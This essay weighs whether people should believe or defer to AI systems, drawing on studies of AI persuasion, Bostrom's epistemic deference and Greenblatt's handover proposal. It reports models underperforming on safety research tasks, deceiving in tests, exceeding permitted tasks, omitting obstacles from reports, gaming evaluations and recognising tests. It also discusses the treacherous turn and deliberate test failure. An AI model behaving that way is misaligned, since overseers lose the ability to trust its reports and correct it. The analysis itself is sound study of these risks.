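People who can't judge a chatbot by its stated confidence may judge it by how well it argues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give a strong reason not to in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations with members of the public, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

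The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters did not improve significantly after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI system gave about 21p more than those who had a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7p.

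The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

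So being persuaded told these participants little about whether a claim was true. If an AI system could persuade half its readers of a claim whether or not it was true, the first fraction in Goldman's proof would be 1, and a reader would learn nothing about the claim's truth from being convinced. A reader who accepts 37 claims he can't check is also taking the AI's word for each of them, though he may think he has reasoned the matter out himself.

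An argument can still be good evidence for a reader who can check it, and some of the models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. But the researchers had told the systems what to argue for, so even a convincing argument gave no indication of how the same systems would have answered a neutral question. The effects on opinion also faded, from about 13 points to 2 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, though someone who consults a chatbot every day would have less time to forget.

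### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The reasoning a model displays is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a chatbot calls a spot on a patient's lung harmless "because its edges are smooth", when its answer depended on the patient being young. The answer may be right for that patient, but a man of seventy who also has a smooth-edged spot and reads the explanation will wrongly think it applies to him too.

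*SWAY* cites experiments from 2026 in which sycophantic replies changed people's moral decisions even though the models claimed to be reasoning neutrally. OpenAI researchers gave matched coding tasks to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. It completed about 10% of the scored items when the task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as work on making models more capable. According to the OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the researchers had first noticed the problem in ordinary work sessions, and in most of these the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as dubious but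 doesn't openly refuse them. On either explanation, someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the underperformance.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described a substantial decrease in "monitorability" compared with GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. This means that people can tell less about what the model is doing from its written reasoning. The Stack reports that Britain's AI Security Institute reviewed the model independently and also found it more opaque than its predecessors. In a November 2026 OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. They based this on two indirect measures, which they call imperfect.

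A reader who can follow a model's reasoning can still use it, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever produced it, and a cited medical trial either supports the advice or doesn't. The problem affects people who can't check the steps and who treat the display of reasoning as a sign of careful thought. It also leaves whoever vouches for the system with one less way to notice when it has gone wrong.

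### Deception

A person who deceives tries to make someone else believe something he does not believe. Philosophers who think that AI systems have no beliefs or intentions may prefer a word other than "deception" for what some of these systems do, but a system can still mislead a user by reporting something that conflicts with information it has.

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI also shelved the model because it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't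 quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on how it reported its work to users.

OpenAI published its safety report on a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A report with such omissions can mislead even if every statement in it is true. If someone asks for the average of a column of sales figures and isn't told that a third of the rows failed to load, they will trust the average more than they should.

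Deception is harder to allow for than ordinary error because it can be selective. Suppose a system's best answers are right 95% of the time. It always gives its best answer on questions people can check, but on the rest it gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Its accuracy on those other questions is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, but its track record will still show 95%. Nobody has shown that any current model behaves like this. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

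Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's statement that its findings don't mean GPT-6 Astra routinely deceives users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the company's checks raised about half as many serious warnings about GPT-6 Astra as about GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that the model misbehaves less or the checks miss more. If 100 bad acts by one model triggered 80 warnings, 100 by a model whose misbehaviour was half as easy to detect would trigger only 40. Checks that look at a model's actions as well as its reasoning are less open to this doubt, so the fall is probably some evidence of real improvement.

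Outside tests avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company tests its own models. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models got a high score by exploiting gaps in a test instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives the rate as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating on a test differs from lying to a user, though a model that rarely fakes its results has less cheating to conceal. Because the rates differ so much, a user with good reason to trust one company's model can't assume that another's deserves the same trust.

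## Whether humans should defer to AI systems far more capable than they are

A patient who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask a doctor, but that would help less if the chatbot knew much more about medicine than any doctor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he proposed a principle of epistemic deference. He argued that a superintelligence's beliefs are probably more likely to be true than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes this as a rule of thumb for humanity as a whole.

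Bostrom makes an exception for topics on which people have good reason to think they are more accurate than the system. For example, a woman may know better than the system what she is thinking if it can't scan her brain. But he adds that if the system knows her opinions, she can also let it judge when they deserve more trust than its own. The principle of deferring to the system then covers nearly every question, including when to defer. That makes it hard to allow for Elga's point that people should not be fully certain of their ability to pick good advisers.

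Bostrom uses the principle to help choose a superintelligence's goals. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong about ethics. People once accepted slavery, and in sixteenth-century Paris they burned cats for entertainment. Giving a superintelligence a fixed goal based on today's moral beliefs might make today's mistakes permanent. Bostrom would instead describe the goal indirectly and let the system work out what fits the description. One such description is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The system would act on its best estimate of this, and only where people's wishes broadly agreed.

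A superintelligence's accuracy is a reason to trust its estimate of what people would wish for, but not to expect it to act on that estimate. So its designers would still have to give it that aim.

### When correction stops helping

The case for deference is most convincing when the gap in accuracy is very large, because a person's own opinion adds less as the adviser improves. Suppose a system answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets only ten wrong. Someone who overrules it on 20 of them can't improve its score, even by catching all ten mistakes, because the other ten changes make right answers wrong. He would also be looking for mistakes that a much better judge missed.

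A large advantage in accuracy is not enough to justify deference, however. The system also needs to report what it has worked out, and its skill has to extend to the question people are asking. If they let it make decisions, it also needs to share their aims, and they need to be able to find and reverse its mistakes.

### From checkable questions to the rest

AI systems have improved very quickly on some hard questions. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of them, and later systems have done far better.

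The available evidence on forecasting is older and less impressive. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' average Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.161 and 0.183, while the site's human forecasters together scored 0.084. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current systems forecast.

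The study also shows that a system's track record is hard to measure, because the models' training data may have described some of the events. Spiro therefore recalculated the scores without the questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and the scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248. This correction probably goes too far, since it also removes any questions that the models answered well without having seen the outcome. Contests about future events avoid this problem. In those that Metaculus ran in 2024 and 2025, AI systems improved steadily but remained behind the best human forecasters.

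An AI system's success in mathematics doesn't show that it is good at forecasting, and success in either doesn't show that it would give good advice on how to govern a country. An astronomer predicts near and distant eclipses by the same method, so success with near ones is a reason to trust predictions of distant ones. It is much harder to know whether an AI system that solves maths problems uses the same abilities when it gives political advice.

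Suppose a system is right on 98% of the questions that people can check. Someone is 80% sure that it is just as accurate on questions nobody can check, and thinks it would otherwise be right on 60% of them. Her credence in its answer to one of these questions should be 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.90. If the best human expert is right on 75% of them, the system is still the better guide. So doubt about whether the system's accuracy carries over to these questions doesn't refute Bostrom's principle, but it may be a reason not to do anything drastic based on the system's answer.

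### If good behaviour proves nothing

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that people could learn what a superintelligence really thinks. A system whose goals conflicted with ours might behave well in tests so that people would release it, and reveal its goals only when nobody could stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn". The system might also fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities.

Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this argument with one from the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that seemingly pointless suffering, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire, is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about God's possible reasons to conclude that the suffering is pointless. Critics object that a sceptical theist who found a bleeding child tied to a tree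 could not tell whether to help, because for all he knew the child's suffering served some greater good. They also say that he could not tell whether God was lying to him.

Danaher thinks that the treacherous turn may have similar consequences. If a superintelligence's good behaviour is no guide to its intentions, no number of successful tests can show that it is safe. Some existing system might even be hiding its abilities already. (His examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz.)

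One response is to treat this as a *reductio*, an argument that a view must be wrong because it leads to absurd conclusions. Hume argued that we can't infer that the sun will rise tomorrow from its always having risen, yet people sensibly ignore this in everyday life, and they could go on trusting careful tests of AI in the same way. The other response is to accept the conclusion and be even more worried than Bostrom, perhaps to the point of stopping AI research. On this view, even the apparent benefits of a superintelligence would not be reassuring, because people might be unable to tell whether they were real. Nor could people defer to it, since they would have no reason to think that its statements matched its beliefs.

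A position between these two seems better. Suppose a system is 80% likely to be trustworthy before any tests. There is a 15% chance that it is untrustworthy and careless, so it passes each test only 90% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is untrustworthy but careful enough to pass every test. If it passes 100 tests, it is almost certainly not the careless kind, and the probability that it is trustworthy rises to 0.80/0.85, or about 94%. But a thousand more tests of the same kind would barely raise that probability.

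So tests provide some evidence, but they can't rule out a system that always recognises when it is being tested. That possibility was negligible for Watson, which is why Danaher's examples sound absurd. It is more likely for a system that can plan and tell when someone is testing it.

### Why many copies are not many advisers

Asking several AI systems the same question helps to check a superintelligence only if the systems make different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by having ten copies of a small language model bet on questions with two possible answers. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies also did no better than a single copy.

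The copies did so badly as a group because they tended to be wrong about the same questions. Let ρ be the correlation between two advisers' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The number of independent advisers that N such advisers are worth is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation between copies was about 0.7, so ten copies were worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent advisers. A thousand copies would also be worth about 1.4, because the formula can never give more than 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The correlation between different families of models was about 0.4. Ten advisers with that correlation are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.5.

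Copies of a model have the same training, so their answers differ mainly because of randomness in how they choose words. Part of that training seems to make their mistakes more alike. When developers trained one model to favour better answers over worse ones, the correlation between its copies' mistakes rose from 0.56 to 0.80.

These were small models, and the questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have increased the correlation. More capable models would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might be just as similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree on an answer when both are wrong. According to Begin and colleagues, it covered more than 350 models and found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable. Using systems from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity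 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these systems choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of the three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula, those three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But this correlation probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because it treats the difference between a forecast and the outcome as an error. Two people who independently forecast a 50% chance of heads for every coin toss will always be off by the same amount in the same direction, which gives a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. Counting identical wrong answers avoids this problem.

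AI systems may also share mistakes with the people who consult them. Spiro found that the models were biased on much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. The comparison covered only five broad topics, so it is weak evidence. But if models learn some of their mistakes from human writing, a person who agrees with an AI system may have made the same mistake.

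Asking several copies of an AI system the same question is useful mainly when they disagree. If half say a bridge is safe and half say it is dangerous, an engineer knows not to rely on any one answer. If they all say it is safe, she has learned little more than she would have from one copy.

### Believing an AI and giving it power

Suppose an AI system tells a mayor that closing a flood barrier tonight would reduce the chance of a flood from 20% to 2%. She can accept both figures and still leave the barrier open, perhaps because closing it would strand a ferry. Or she can let the system control the barrier. She needs the system to be accurate and honest if she is going to believe it. If she gives it control, she also needs it to count stranding the ferry as a harm, because an expert with different aims can make bad decisions for her even when its probabilities are accurate.

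Bostrom thinks that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might not care about people. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) considers an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom does. Danaher also has some sympathy for the idea that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them. But it is possible to know a moral truth without acting on it, as when a fraudster knows that fraud is wrong. So even a system that is excellent at answering moral questions may not do what its answers recommend.

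The mayor also needs to consider whether she could undo a mistake. Suppose her staff make the wrong decision 10% of the time and the system makes it 1% of the time. If her staff's mistakes last a year before someone corrects them, each of their decisions causes an average of 0.1 years of harm. If the city could not take back control from the system and its mistakes lasted 50 years, the average would be 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 years. Handing over control would then cause five times as much harm, even though the system makes a tenth as many mistakes.

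Keeping the decision doesn't fully protect the mayor, because a system that controls what she believes can largely control what she does. To get the barrier closed, it could falsely report a 90% chance of a flood. She still needs a way to check its reports. But keeping the decision helps, because she can stop listening to an adviser that turns out to be dishonest, while she may not be able to regain control of the barrier once she has given it up.

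### Greenblatt on handing over

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses "deferring" mainly to mean giving AI systems power. His February 2026 post for Redwood Research, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, describes AI systems doing nearly all the work of developing their successors, managing other serious risks and making strategic decisions. He expects this to become hard to avoid, because systems about as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast, and anyone who insisted on human work would fall behind. If there is little time, he thinks deferring in this way is probably the best available strategy, though he doesn't argue for this in the post. He also thinks it would be extremely risky and that buying more time would be much better.

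Competition explains why people might give AI systems power, but it doesn't show that the systems deserve it. If a company lets an AI system negotiate its contracts because its rivals do, it has no new reason to think the contracts are good.

Greenblatt sets demanding conditions for deferring to AI systems. The systems must not secretly work against people while appearing to cooperate. They must let people correct them or shut them down through an official process, and must not try to seize power. They need good judgement on questions where they get little or no feedback, and must do their best even on work that nobody can check. They must keep meeting these conditions through the equivalent of years or decades of human work. As a rough standard, he suggests that people should be as comfortable with the systems as they would be with a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers doing the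 same work.

He would hand over first to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, rather than directly to systems far more capable than people. The less capable systems are easier for people to oversee and less likely to be schemers. They would then help decide whether to build and trust more capable ones.

This plan depends on each generation of systems handling the next one well. If each handover had a 5% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure in ten handovers would be about 40%. Greenblatt hopes that sufficiently trustworthy, wise and competent systems would make their successors more so. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference", after the way a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each handover, the chance of at least one failure in ten would be just under 10%.

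Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it would be to get into. He is more worried that it may be very hard to reach than that it may not exist. If systems start well inside it, he tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90%, even with only about a month's lead over those risks.

A sceptic can object that this estimate leaves out much of the difficulty. Greenblatt mostly assumes that someone has already made sure the systems are not schemers, which he accepts is a large part of the problem. If good behaviour can raise confidence in a system only so far, as in the example of the 100 tests, people may never be sure that his assumption holds.

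Greenblatt also considers the objection that good judgement about AI safety must be very hard to achieve, because experts disagree so much about it. He replies that AI systems could settle many of these disagreements by gathering evidence, and that poor judgement might make the work several times slower without ruining it. He also points out that human researchers would face the same difficulty. This is a reasonable answer to someone who would leave the work to human researchers, but it is less convincing against someone who would rather wait, because people working slowly have more chance to notice one another's mistakes than they would with systems running 30 times as fast.

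Greenblatt wants people to keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources beyond it. Bostrom would let a superintelligence work out what people's values imply. Greenblatt's approach seems safer, because disagreement about values may not come from one side knowing less, and people may want to understand such decisions as well as get them right.

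It is also hard to maintain. Greenblatt accepts that the systems would face moral questions during their work, such as how persuasive they should be when they lobby a government. If the systems make thousands of smaller decisions first, people may have few real choices left about the larger ones.

### Options between deferring and refusing

People can defer to a system on some tasks and not on others, and Greenblatt expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference does. If systems are good at research but bad at strategy, for instance, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems improve. This limits the damage from known weaknesses, but it works less well when a strategic decision depends on research that only the systems understand.

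Sometimes people can check a result without trusting whoever produced it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone offered 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. Similarly, in formal verification, an AI system writes its proof in a precise language, and a much simpler program checks that each step follows from the ones before. A checker that works properly will reject an invalid step, even if the system is dishonest and persuasive.

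The user still has to trust the checking program and make sure that the system has proved the right thing. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a lift never moves with its doors open. The system might give her a valid proof about a mathematical model of the lift in which the doors never open. She can guard against this by studying the model, which may be much easier than following the proof. But formal proof cannot settle many important questions, such as whether a country should sign a treaty, and much of the work Greenblatt wants to hand over involves such questions.

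People could also refuse to accept an answer until the system gives reasons they can follow. This helps if they can check each step, but an argument they merely find convincing may be wrong. The rule can also make people less accurate. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, but people can follow its reasons in only 60% of cases. In the rest they rely on their own judgement, which is right 75% of the time. They will then be right in 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 75%, or about 89% of cases, instead of 98%. That loss may be acceptable if the system might be dishonest or a mistake would be hard to reverse, but it is too large for ordinary questions on which the system has a good record.

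Finally, people can delay the handover. Greenblatt thinks a few extra years would make it much easier to test whether systems are fit to take over. But he warns against delaying it while continuing to build more powerful systems, since this would make the eventual handover more dangerous.

Delay is also difficult if only some people agree to it. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI systems advised caution. Some groups might listen while others raced ahead. Good advice and trustworthy promises may be enough to hold everyone back if each group would rather wait provided the others do too. But if each would rather race whatever the others do, they will also need an enforceable agreement.
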